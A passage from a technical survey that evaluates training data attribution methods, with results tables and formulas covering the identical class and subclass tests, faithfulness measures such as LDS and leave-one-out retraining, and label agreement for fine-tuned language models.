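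| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| TREC, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| AGNews, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Vehicle, MLP | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Vehicle, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Segment, MLP | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Segment, logistic regression | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

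On the identical subclass tests, Grad-Cos averages 0.75 for the first example and 0.33 for the first ten, compared with 0.996 and 0.96 on the identical class tests. On the small CIFAR10 network, its first example comes from the wrong subclass more than half the time, and all ten examples come from the right subclass in only about 1% of lists. The handwritten digits are much easier, but the raw cosine already finds the right digit there 95% of the time.

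On MobileNetV2, Grad-Dot has a success rate of 0.20 on the first example, no better than a method that knows only the group. But on the Vehicle data with the MLP, it beats Grad-Cos on the first ten examples, by 0.39 to 0.16. This isn't necessarily evidence in favour of Grad-Dot, since a fixed list for each group could score 0.5 on the same test.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend Grad-Cos partly because it has the highest average on this test. On the seven networks alone, however, the cosine of all hidden layers averages 0.74 on the first example, compared with 0.72 for Grad-Cos. On MobileNetV2, the scores are 0.71 and 0.54, respectively. This makes the case for Grad-Cos weaker here than on the identical class test.

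A method's success depends heavily on which hidden layers it uses. On MobileNetV2, distance in the last hidden layer has a success rate of 1.00 on the identical class test and 0.29 on the identical subclass test. On the first ten examples, the rates are 0.98 and 0.00. The last layer only has to separate the classes the model was trained on, so if cats and trucks are in the same group, training on two groups does little to keep them apart there. Earlier layers probably preserve more of the differences between them.

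*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with other methods. It ran both tests on 4,000 test images from each of two datasets.

| Method | MNIST, class | MNIST, subclass | CIFAR10, class | CIFAR10, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, with compressed gradients | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| DualView | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.868 | 0.486 |
| Representer points | 0.763 | 0.300 | 0.614 | 0.358 |
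| Influence function | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.835 | 0.480 |

DualView, Yolcu and colleagues' own method, replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose weights combine a small number of training examples. It ties with gradient similarity on the class test but falls far behind it on the subclass test. DualView, representer points and the influence function all use only the last layer in this comparison. Yolcu and colleagues give 0.1 as the random score for both tests, but that baseline is too low for the subclass test if a method can identify the group.

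### Whether the model recognizes the subclasses

The residual cosine explains much of Grad-Cos's success on the identical class test, but it doesn't help with subclasses. Hanawa and colleagues found that its success rate when used alone was about chance level. With only two groups, it has the same value for every training example in the predicted group, so it can't distinguish a cat from a truck within that group.

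For logistic regression, the only other factor in Grad-Cos is the cosine of the inputs. Grad-Cos therefore ranks examples within the predicted group by the similarity of their raw inputs, and the model's weights affect the ranking only through the prediction. On AGNews, the success rate rises from 0.53 for the raw cosine to 0.72 for Grad-Cos, because Grad-Cos ranks the other group lower.

Hanawa and colleagues themselves raise the related objection that a model trained on two groups may never learn to tell the subclasses apart. If so, an attribution method's failure to separate them should not count against the method, and an explanation that did separate them might describe the data better than it describes the model.

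Hanawa and colleagues base their reply on plots of the hidden layers. For each example, they joined the activations of all hidden layers into one long vector and projected it onto a plane with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbours together where possible. Examples from different subclasses were not completely mixed. The clusters were fairly clear for MNIST and TREC, but vague, without explicit boundaries, for CIFAR10 and AGNews. Hanawa and colleagues conclude that the models capture the subclasses, though perhaps not perfectly.

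The reply is only partly convincing. The early layers of a network stay close to its input, so some of the clusters may come from the data rather than from what the model learned. Clusters in the activations also don't show that the model uses them to predict the group. And Grad-Cos scores closest to the group-only baseline on the datasets with vague clusters, so its low scores there could be due to either the method or the model.

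An explanation can pass the test even if the model ignores subclasses. The raw cosine doesn't use the model, yet it passes on 95% of the MNIST inputs. Hanawa and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that any explanation will fail the test for such a model. A high success rate is evidence that the retrieved examples resemble the input, but only weak evidence that the model recognizes the subclass.

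### Counting repeated explanations

A method could pass even the subclass test by returning one fixed cat for every cat and one fixed truck for every truck. Detecting this requires comparing the explanations of different inputs. Barshan and colleagues did so by counting the distinct training images across all their lists. Bareeva and colleagues turn the count into a ratio, which they call top-k cardinality. If $e_i$ is the set of the first $k$ examples for test input $i$, and there are $n$ test inputs, the ratio is

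$$\frac{\left| \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} e_i \right|}{n \, k} .$$

The ratio equals 1 if no example repeats and $1/n$ if all $n$ inputs get the same list. Barshan and colleagues' count gives a ratio of 0.10 for the influence function, using 10,000 test images and five examples per image.

A higher ratio isn't always better. A random ranking of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10 would score about 0.63 in the same setting, far more than the influence function, because random lists rarely overlap much. Some repetition is reasonable, since two nearly identical test images should get similar explanations. The ratio is most useful for detecting very low diversity in a method that already does well on the class or subclass test.

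The size of the training set also limits the ratio. With 5,000 training images and 50,000 places to fill, the ratio can't exceed 0.1. Two ratios are comparable only if $n$, $k$ and the training set are the same.

### HD-Explain and the search for an altered copy

Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2025), in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, use the same ratio, which they call coverage, and add a test with a known right answer. They alter a training image slightly, treat the result as a test input, and check whether the method ranks the original first. The hit rate is the share of altered images for which it does. This test is much stricter than the subclass test because only one training example counts as correct.

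They proposed both measures alongside a new attribution method, HD-Explain, which is based on the kernelized Stein discrepancy. This discrepancy measures how poorly a dataset fits a model's probability distribution. It is an average over pairs of examples, and HD-Explain uses each pair's value as a relevance score.

Let $a$ and $b$ be two examples, each an input joined to a vector that encodes its label. Let $k(a, b)$ be an ordinary measure of their similarity, and let $u_a$ combine the gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the input and the log-probabilities of all the classes. The score is

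$$\kappa(a, b) = \nabla_a \cdot \nabla_b k + k \, \langle u_a, u_b \rangle + \langle \nabla_a k, u_b \rangle + \langle \nabla_b k, u_a \rangle .$$

The first term depends only on the data. The second compares the model's responses to the two examples and weights the result by the examples' similarity. Sarvmaili and colleagues conjecture that the last two terms reflect how the prediction would change if the training example were closer to the test input. As with Grad-Cos, the model's prediction is used as the test input's label.

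The gradients are taken with respect to the input instead of the parameters, which saves a lot of memory. For a CIFAR10 image, $u_a$ has 3,082 entries, one for each of the 3,072 pixel values and one for each of the ten classes. A full parameter gradient for the ResNet-18 in the experiments has about 11 million.

Sarvmaili and colleagues compared HD-Explain with the influence function, representer points and TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over training. To keep the computation manageable, they limited the three existing methods to the last layer and used only the final checkpoint for TracIn, which makes it Grad-Dot on the last layer. They tested the methods on CIFAR10, photographs of house numbers, brain scans and ovarian tissue images. When the alteration was a little random noise, the existing methods had hit rates of about 10% or less, while HD-Explain had more than 80%. The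 existing methods' coverage was between 10% and 50%, and HD-Explain's was substantially higher. The existing methods tended to give similar lists for inputs with the same predicted class, much like the fixed list at the start of this section.

The low hit rates are less surprising than they look, because all three existing methods use dot products, which can rank a longer vector above an exact copy. A cosine or a distance always gives an exact copy the best possible score, so Grad-Cos would probably do well on a slightly noisy copy, but the comparison doesn't include it. Sarvmaili and colleagues also left out relative influence, arguing that such variants offer no fundamental improvement, which is doubtful given how much normalization improves results on the identical class test.

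A search for the nearest image in raw pixels would find a slightly noisy copy almost every time without using the model. Flipping the image horizontally is a better check because it destroys the match between pixels but keeps the content. HD-Explain's hit rate fell on flipped images, but a variant that works on the last hidden layer was less affected.

The choice of $k$ helps explain this. By default, HD-Explain uses

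$$k(a, b) = e^{-\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Every term of the score then contains $k$ as a factor, so an example whose pixels are far from the test image gets a score near zero, however similar the model's responses are. Replacing this function with one that falls off more slowly improved the hit rate, especially on flipped images.

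The label has a weaker effect. A different label adds 2 to the squared distance, which multiplies $k$ by $e^{-2\gamma}$ but doesn't exclude the example. HD-Explain can therefore fail the identical class test. It did so when the network labeled a photograph of a bird "cat" with low confidence and HD-Explain returned a deer. The influence function and TracIn returned examples that matched the predicted label, but Sarvmaili and colleagues saw no visual pattern linking them to the photograph. They regard the deer as a useful sign that the prediction was uncertain.

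In their discussion of limitations, Sarvmaili and colleagues attribute examples from other classes to noisy data and overlapping decision boundaries, and note that such examples also appear when a low-confidence prediction is correct. They also report that the top examples resemble the test image in colour palette, background and object position. On the brain scans, HD-Explain returned images with the same scanning orientation as the test image. They consider this better than the existing methods' results, but no medical expert judged the examples, and a scan's orientation probably has little to do with the type of tumour in it.

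## How the test relates to faithfulness

A brain scan in the training data can have the right label and orientation without having affected the prediction. The identical class test can't detect this because it only compares labels. Faithfulness measures compare a ranking with the model's behaviour, usually after a change to the model or its training data.

### What the faithfulness measures compare

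| Measure | What it compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model randomization test | rankings from a trained model and an untrained one | a second set of scores, but no training |
| Leave-one-out retraining | an example's score and the change in loss without it | one training run per training example |
| Linear datamodeling score | summed scores of random subsets and the outputs of models trained on them | one run per subset |
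| Removal of the top k | the test loss before and after retraining without the k top-ranked examples | one run per test input and method |
| Top-1 agreement with a retrained reference | the group a method ranks first and the group whose removal matters most | one run per group |

Hanawa and colleagues use the model randomization test, which they borrowed from research on saliency maps, as their minimal requirement for faithfulness. For each test input, they rank the training set twice, once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialized one, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is near 0 if the orders are unrelated. It is 1 if they are identical, which means that the ranking does not depend on anything the model learned.

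Hanawa and colleagues require a "small" correlation without fixing a limit. Unrelated rankings would have a correlation within ±0.088 in 95% of cases, but they fail only the scores whose correlation exceeds 0.7 on at least one dataset. Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passes despite a correlation of 0.60 on the Segment network. A method that returns random numbers would also pass, so a low correlation is weak evidence of faithfulness.

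Leave-one-out retraining measures the leave-one-out effect directly. If $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ is the result of training without example $i$, the effect on the test loss is

$$\ell(z_t; \hat{\theta}_{-i}) - \ell(z_t; \hat{\theta}).$$

A positive value means that the example supported the prediction. The influence function estimates this quantity, so it is well suited to the comparison. Measuring the quantity directly for the 6,000 training items in AGNews would take 6,000 extra training runs.

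The linear datamodeling score (LDS) needs far fewer runs because it leaves out many examples at once. An evaluator draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, trains a model on each, and records $f_j$, the output of model $j$ for the class being explained. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up its scores over the subset. The LDS for one test input is the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and outputs:

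$$\rho\left( \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S_j} R(z_t, z_i) \Big\}_{j=1}^{m}, \; \{ f_j \}_{j=1}^{m} \right).$$

The evaluator averages this over the test inputs and uses the same $m$ models for every input and attribution method. Using the sum assumes that the effects of individual examples are additive, but Heo and colleagues showed that this is a poor assumption for near-duplicates.

The LDS depends on the whole ranking, and the first ten places barely affect it. When two methods' scores are summed over random subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between the sums equals the ordinary correlation between the methods' scores over the full training set. Suppose one method's 5,000 scores follow a bell curve, and a second method gives the same scores except that the top ten examples get the average score. The correlation between their scores is still about 0.99, so their LDS would be nearly the same,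 even though their top tens would have no examples in common.

Removing the top k examples and retraining is the closest counterpart to the top-k class test, because both judge the same short list. If $E_k$ is the list for a test input and $\mathcal{D}$ the training set, the measure is

$$\ell(z_t; \hat{\theta}(\mathcal{D} \setminus E_k)) - \ell(z_t; \hat{\theta}(\mathcal{D})).$$

Testing 500 inputs takes 500 runs for each method and each $k$. Researchers often report this kind of measure together with the LDS. *Daunce* (2025) reports leading results on both the LDS and the removal of the most influential subset. It derives its scores from how the losses of different examples vary together across slightly altered models.

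Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, apply the idea to image generators and to whole groups of training images, such as a CIFAR10 class or an artistic style. Their reference is a model retrained without group $g$, and the group's influence on a generated image $x$ is

$$\text{ELBO}(x; \theta_{\text{full}}) - \text{ELBO}(x; \theta_{-g}).$$

A group's reference value is the difference in the image's ELBO between the full model and a model retrained without that group. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model gives to the image. Top-1 agreement is high when an attribution method usually picks the group with the largest reference value. For the ten CIFAR10 classes, computing the reference values requires eleven models, one trained on everything and ten that each leave out one class. GUDA avoids most of this retraining by fine-tuning the full model to forget each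 group, which is about 100 times faster on CIFAR10. For large generators, the reference values are approximate because each retrained model starts from the same pretrained model instead of from scratch.

Murata and colleagues also ranked the groups by their average similarity to the generated image, using CLIP, a network that represents images as vectors. This baseline could be competitive at ordering the top three groups, but it was typically worse at identifying the most influential one. Similarity was therefore useful but imperfect for predicting influence, even for whole groups.

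### Passing without being faithful, and the reverse

Whether an attribution method passes the class test is logically independent of whether it is faithful, because all four combinations are possible. For example, a method does both if it attributes a one-nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction to the nearest training example. The classifier copies that example's label, so the example is the entire basis of the prediction and always has the predicted label.

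A label lookup, which scores training examples only by whether they have the predicted label, passes the top-k test at every $k$ up to the size of the class. It isn't faithful, because it gives every example in the class the same score, whether or not that example influenced the prediction.

The lookup can even pass the model randomization test. With ten equally common classes, an untrained model agrees with the trained model's prediction on about one input in ten. The two lookup rankings are then identical, with a correlation of 1. On the other inputs they favour different classes, and the correlation is $-1/9$. The average is

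$$\frac{1}{10} \times 1 + \frac{9}{10} \times \left( -\frac{1}{9} \right) = 0 .$$

This assumes that the evaluator uses the untrained model's own predicted label for its ranking. If the evaluator kept the trained model's label, the two rankings would always be identical and the lookup would fail. Hanawa and colleagues report near-zero correlations for Grad-Cos on logistic regression, which suggests that they used the untrained model's label, because keeping the trained model's label would put mostly examples of the same class at the top of both rankings.

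Their results for the MNIST network show how little the two kinds of test have to do with each other:

| Relevance score | Class test, first example | Class test, first ten | Correlation with untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw input | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
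| Grad-Dot | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Influence function | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Distance between raw images finds the right label 93% of the time because images of the same digit look alike, but it gives exactly the same ranking whether or not the model has learned anything. On the CIFAR10 network, where images of the same class vary much more, it fails both the identical class test, with a success rate of 26%, and the randomization test, with a correlation of 1.00. The influence function and the Fisher kernel pass the randomization test, but their results on both tests are what random numbers would produce.

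The remaining combination is a faithful ranking that fails the class test. Suppose a classifier uses only an animal's weight and predicts "cat" or "dog", whichever class has the closer average. The training cats weigh 1, 2 and 3 kg, and the training dogs weigh 6, 7 and 14 kg, so the averages are 2 and 9 kg. A new animal weighing 5 kg is 3 kg from the cat average and 4 kg from the dog average, so the classifier labels it a cat, with a margin of 1 kg.

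Retraining this classifier only means recomputing an average, so the leave-one-out effects are exact:

| Example left out | New margin for "cat" | New prediction | Support the example gave to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg dog | −1.5 | dog | 2.5 |
| 3 kg cat | 0.5 | cat | 0.5 |
| 2 kg cat | 1.0 | cat | 0.0 |
| 1 kg cat | 1.5 | cat | −0.5 |
| 7 kg dog | 2.0 | cat | −1.0 |
| 6 kg dog | 2.5 | cat | −1.5 |

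The 14 kg dog is the only example whose removal changes the prediction, so a ranking by the true effects puts it first and fails the identical class test. The heavy dog raises the average so much that a 5 kg animal no longer looks like a dog. That explanation is reasonable, even though "This is a cat because of a 14 kg dog" sounds absurd by itself. The outlier in the earlier softmax example lowered the test loss in a similar way, by making a rival class less likely.

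Leave-one-out effects aren't a perfect standard either. If a photograph's two nearest neighbours are both labelled "cat", removing either one doesn't change a one-nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction. Both examples then have an effect of zero, even though the classifier copied its label from one of them. Removing both at once may change the prediction, which is one reason to test the whole list.

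### What a failed test implies about an attribution

Failing the class test proves an attribution wrong only if the examples that caused a prediction always share its label. Bareeva and colleagues present this premise as the intuition that examples of the same class are more likely than others to help the model decide correctly. That intuition supports the claim that these examples tend to share the prediction's label, but the test requires them to share it every time.

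The tendency has a sound basis. A classifier that never saw the label "cat" has no reason to predict it, so the cats as a group are essential to any "cat" prediction. Each cat also makes the class more common in the training data. In a model whose outputs reflect how common the classes are, removing $k$ of $n_c$ cats multiplies the odds of "cat" by about

$$\frac{n_c - k}{n_c},$$

even if those cats look nothing like the test image. With 106 cats, removing ten lowers a probability of 0.70 to about 0.68. With 500 cats, it lowers it only to about 0.696.

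Neither argument applies to every highly ranked example. The cats can be essential as a group even if any single one is dispensable, because the others take its place. Examples from other classes, such as the heavy dog, help set the boundary. An example with the same label may also not support the prediction, as Koh and Liang's harmful 7s and the 1 kg cat show.

If the training examples that cause a prediction tend to share its label, a faithful method should rank an example with that label first more often than chance. The influence function's success rate of 0.09 on the MNIST network, which is about chance level, is hard to reconcile with that. A moderate shortfall is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a method that scores 0.8 could still be more faithful than one that scores 0.99.

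One could test the premise by ranking examples by their measured effects on retrained models and computing the label share at $k$. Datamodels, which estimate each example's effect from many retrained models, could also provide this ranking. If the label share were close to 1, a failed test would be good evidence of a wrong attribution. Hanawa and colleagues did not retrain without individual examples, so their experiments can't show whether the premise holds.

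Hanawa and colleagues claimed only that the class test is a minimal check of plausibility, not of faithfulness, and acknowledged that their criteria covered limited aspects of both. They advise against using a score that fails the test to justify predictions with similar examples. That advice would still hold if Grad-Dot found training examples that really caused a prediction but justified it poorly. The objection that the test does not measure faithfulness applies to later work that uses it to rank methods by the general quality of their attributions.

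Influence functions may also estimate the leave-one-out effect poorly. Bareeva and colleagues describe the estimate as a single Newton step, a correction based on the slope and curvature of the loss around the trained model. Retraining starts from scratch and can end at a different minimum if the loss has several. When an influence function returns an example with a different label, the true cause may have that label, or the estimate may be wrong.

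The influence function's estimate should be better for logistic regression, because the loss is convex. In Barshan and colleagues' retraining experiment on handwritten digits, removing the training example that the influence function ranked first changed the test loss about twice as much as removing the nearest neighbour. In Hanawa and colleagues' experiment with the same type of model and data, the influence function's success rate on the class test for the top-ranked example was 0.26, against 0.88 for distance between raw images. These results suggest that one method can be better than another at finding examples whose removal changes the loss, yet much worse at the class test, but the evidence is tentative because the two teams may have computed the Hessian differently.

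### Noise in leave-one-out effects

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* expresses a network's final parameters as a function of the training data, settings such as the learning rate, and random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different losses on the same test input. Removing one example from thousands usually has a tiny effect that this variation can easily hide. According to Bareeva and colleagues, noise dominates leave-one-out effects in practical deep learning.

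Noise can make even a ranking based on real retraining fail the class test. Take 5,000 training images in ten equal classes. Suppose that removing any of the 500 images with the predicted label raises the test loss by $\delta$, and that removing any other image has no effect. The premise that causes share the predicted label is then exactly true. Suppose also that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of $10\delta$. Averaging over $r$ runs for each removed image reduces this to $10\delta / \sqrt{r}$. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected results are:

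| Runs per removed image | Total runs | Label share at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 2,000,000 | 0.99 |

With one run per image, the label share is barely above the chance level of 0.10, even though every cause has the predicted label. A low label share in a ranking by retraining is therefore evidence against the premise only if the researchers repeated the runs often enough. The factor of ten is an assumption, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of that factor.

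The LDS is less affected by noise from each training run because it makes much larger changes to the data. When the subsets are random halves of 5,000 examples, the sum of the effects in a subset varies about $\sqrt{5000/4} \approx 35$ times as much as the individual effects do, while the noise stays about the same size. Removing the top ten examples falls in between, since their combined effect is roughly ten times that of one example if their effects don't overlap.

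### How methods rank on different measures

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) compared nine attribution methods on seven measures in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*. They used networks for MNIST, CIFAR10 and AwA2 (animal photographs) and explained 2,000 test images from each. Their version of the class test measures what share of the first five examples have the predicted label. The other measures are the subclass test, the LDS, two tests of retraining on selected data, and searches for mislabelled examples and for a planted shortcut.

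Yolcu and colleagues' own method, DualDA, is a later form of DualView. On AwA2 it had a perfect score on the class test. Most of the other methods scored below 0.2, and the exceptions they name are representer points, TracIn and Arnoldi (a fast approximation of the influence function). On the LDS, which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of retrained models, DualDA came third, behind two methods that did no better than it on the class test.

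DualDA's perfect class score follows almost entirely from its formula. The score of training example $i$ for class $c$ is

$$\lambda_{ic} \, \langle h_i, h_t \rangle ,$$

where $h_i$ and $h_t$ are the last-layer activations. The method's constraints make $\lambda_{ic}$ zero or positive when the example carries label $c$, and zero or negative otherwise. In many networks, including the common ResNet designs, these activations are never negative, so the product $\langle h_i, h_t \rangle$ isn't negative either. An example with a different label then can't have a positive score. DualDA passes whenever at least $k$ examples of the predicted class have positive scores, regardless of whether those examples affected the original network.

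In the 2024 comparison, DualView tied with gradient similarity and did not get a perfect score, possibly because that comparison used the true class instead of the predicted one. If so, two methods that always return training examples with the predicted label would both get a score equal to the model's accuracy.

Grad-Cos scored low on AwA2, although it almost always passed in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments. The implementation may be the reason. Yolcu and colleagues compressed each gradient, which has more than 25 million entries for their AwA2 network, to 128 random projections. This typically adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$ to a cosine near zero. Among 30,000 training images, the largest such error would be about 0.35, enough to rank an unrelated image first if the true matches have modest cosines. The low score is therefore weak evidence against Grad-Cos with full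 gradients.

DualDA has a setting, $C$, that controls how many training examples get a non-zero score, with high values leaving only a few. On MNIST, DualDA stayed in the lead on the class test when $C$ changed, but its coreset selection results changed greatly. To evaluate coreset selection, Yolcu and colleagues keep the training images with the largest average absolute scores over the test set, retrain on those alone, and measure the new model's performance.

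| Method on MNIST | Accuracy after retraining on the top 10% |
|---|---|
| DualDA, $C = 10^{-9}$ | 40.81% |
| DualDA, $C = 10^{-7}$ | 43.20% |
| DualDA, $C = 10^{-5}$ | 83.23% |
| DualDA, $C = 10^{-3}$ | 98.24% |
| DualDA, $C = 10$ | 98.35% |
| Grad-Dot | 98.31% |
| Grad-Cos | 94.50% |

In coreset selection, Grad-Cos did worst of the eight methods other than DualDA, and Grad-Dot was among the best. Their order was reversed on the class test in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments. Coreset selection is an indirect measure of faithfulness, because it evaluates one list for the whole test set and counts harmful examples as well as helpful ones. The results still show that the class test can fail to detect differences that matter a great deal when the model is retrained.

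In the shortcut search, Yolcu and colleagues add a mark, such as a small box, to some training images of one class, so that the network learns to associate the mark with that class. They then add the mark to images from other classes and check whether the attribution method ranks the marked training images first. On MNIST, DualDA scored perfectly at $C = 10^{-9}$, the setting with the worst coreset result, but failed for values from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. On AwA2, DualDA scored perfectly, representer points scored 0.2 and the remaining methods failed almost completely.

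This search has an advantage over both the class test and leave-one-out retraining because the researchers planted the cause and so know what it is. In Bareeva and colleagues' version, a yellow box appears on 20% of the training images labeled "pomegranate". When the network misclassifies another boxed image as a pomegranate, every pomegranate in the training set passes the class test, but only the boxed ones explain the mistake. A label lookup that ordered the pomegranates at random would find a boxed one about 20% of the time. The search is limited, however, because planted causes are unusually clear and, in this design, all share the predicted label.

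Average ranks across such different measures are hard to interpret. When Yolcu and colleagues average ranks over all seven measures, DualDA comes fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR10 and first on AwA2. The average gives the class test, which DualDA passes largely by construction, as much weight as the LDS. Reporting plausibility and faithfulness separately would prevent a method's success on one from raising its score on the other.

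The quanda toolkit sorts the measures into three categories, which helps with this:

| Category in quanda | Measures |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | linear datamodeling score |
| Downstream tasks | class detection, subclass detection, mislabelling detection, shortcut detection |
| Heuristics | model randomization, top-k cardinality, mixed datasets |

In their toolkit, Bareeva and colleagues call the identical class test "class detection" and describe it as the task of inferring a test input's label from the labels of the highest-ranked training examples. But a user of a classifier already has the predicted label, so the task has little practical value. The test would fit better among the heuristics, which check whether explanations have properties that people expect.

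The mixed-datasets measure is closer to a causal test than its category suggests. In their demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues add 200 panda sketches, all labelled "basketball", to a set of photographs. If the model classifies a new panda sketch as a basketball, a good attribution method should retrieve the training sketches rather than photographs of basketballs. The class test can't distinguish between the two because both have the predicted label.

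The demonstration is a poor basis for choosing between methods. Bareeva and colleagues warn that they computed influence functions and TracIn from the last layer alone, and that they ran TRAK on a single trained model, although it is designed to average over several. Both shortcuts lower the quality of the scores.

### Informative scores from untrained models

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied attribution without access to the model being explained. They found that untrained models can still give informative scores. Substitute models also worked well if they had the target's type of architecture, even at a different size. Substitutes with a different type of architecture failed, even after training to imitate the target's outputs. Much of the information in a score may therefore come from the data and the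 architecture rather than from what a particular model learned.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS can't evaluate attributions for one specific trained model. The retrained models share that model's training procedure, but none of them is the model whose prediction needs explaining. If two networks with different random starts make the same prediction for different reasons, the LDS compares both explanations with the same set of outputs from the retrained models. A method can therefore get a good LDS by describing what such networks typically do.

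The class test has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Softmax regression with every weight at zero gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, so its prediction is an arbitrary choice among them. Its errors are evenly spread, so if the inputs are pixel values with some overlap, Grad-Cos ranks every example with the predicted label above all the others. Grad-Cos therefore passes the test at every $k$ up to the size of the class, even though the model has learned nothing.

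The model randomization test is meant to catch scores that don't depend on training, but informative scores from untrained models make its results harder to interpret as well. Suppose that scores from the untrained and trained models have correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the true effects. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then at least

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)} .$$

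If both correlations are 0.4, this lower limit is −0.68, so the two sets of scores can be unrelated even though both are informative. If both are 0.8, the limit is 0.28. An evaluator who accepted only values within ±0.088 would then reject the method because its scores were accurate on both models.

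## Label agreement as a test for language models

A classifier predicts a label from a fixed list, so an evaluator can compare its prediction directly with the label of a training example. A language model generates text, and most of its training texts have no class labels. Researchers who want to use label agreement therefore need a substitute for these labels.

### What takes the place of the class

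| Substitute | A retrieved training text agrees if it |
|---|---|
| Task type | sets the same kind of task as the test example, such as reversing the words of a sentence |
| Source dataset | comes from the same collection |
| Safety label | has the same mark, safe or unsafe |
| Fact | states the fact that the model has to supply |
| Grammatical property | contains the same construction |

These substitutes change what the test measures. A predicted label is part of the model's output, but a task type or source dataset is a property of the test example and stays the same whatever the model writes. If a model answers an arithmetic problem with nonsense, an attribution method can still pass by retrieving another arithmetic problem. Hanawa and colleagues' argument from plausibility therefore applies only loosely to language models. Most researchers who use the test on language models instead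 treat agreement as a sign that a method has found influential data, even though label agreement and faithfulness are logically independent.

Gradient-based scores also benefit less from the label with language models than with classifiers. A language model's loss is the sum of the losses on each word of the response, so its gradient reflects the class only as far as those words do. A one-word response such as "joyful" fully identifies the class, but when the class is the source dataset, the response may contain few clues to it.

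### Same-class retrieval after fine-tuning

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, introduced a fast approximation of the influence function for fine-tuned models, meaning models that received further training on a smaller dataset. It suits LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters alone. The influence function needs the inverse of an average over training examples. DataInf averages the inverses instead:

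$$\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I \right)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left( g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I \right)^{-1} .$$

Each term on the right has a simple closed form, so the method never inverts a large matrix. The two sides are not equal in general, and the bound on the error grows with the number of trained parameters.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on three text datasets, each with ten classes and with 90 training and ten test examples per class. They also fine-tuned an image generator on images covering three styles and 31 subjects. They used two measures, AUC and recall. AUC is the probability that a random training example from the test example's class scores higher than a random one from another class, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. Recall is the same as coverage.

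| Task | Grad-Dot, AUC | Grad-Dot, recall | DataInf, AUC | DataInf, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.999 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Arithmetic, answers only | 0.770 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Arithmetic, with reasoning | 0.772 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Image style | 0.692 | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.687 |
| Image subject | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.865 | 0.315 |

On arithmetic, Grad-Dot's recall has a standard deviation of 0.388 across test examples. This would be 0.44 if every example had a recall of either 0 or 1, so Grad-Dot must find nearly the whole class for some problems and almost none of it for many others.

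Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the class is only a proxy for influence, which they used because few quantitative measures exist. In a separate experiment that illustrates the risk of relying on a proxy, DataInf sometimes detected mislabelled examples better than the exact influence function it approximates. It can't have estimated influence more accurately than the exact function, so its better results must have come from something else.

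*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* reports much worse results for two smaller models, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. Its Grammars and MathQA datasets are the sentence transformations and the arithmetic with reasoning from the *DataInf* experiments. Its third dataset, Emotion, contains sentences in five classes, such as sad and fearful. Besides Grad-Dot and DataInf, the paper tests LiSSA, which approximates the influence function by repeated updates, and representation similarity, which compares final-layer activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). The table gives the percentage of test examples whose top-ranked training example has the same class. Chance is 20% on Emotion and 10% on the others.

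| Method | Emotion, Llama2 | Emotion, Mistral | Grammars, Llama2 | Grammars, Mistral | MathQA, Llama2 | MathQA, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 26.7 | 43.8 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| LiSSA | 27.2 | 43.7 | 15.0 | 54.1 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| DataInf | 33.2 | 35.5 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| Representation similarity | 88.5 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two studies disagree sharply about coverage on the datasets they share:

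| Dataset | Method | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | Grad-Dot | 0.985 | 0.126 |
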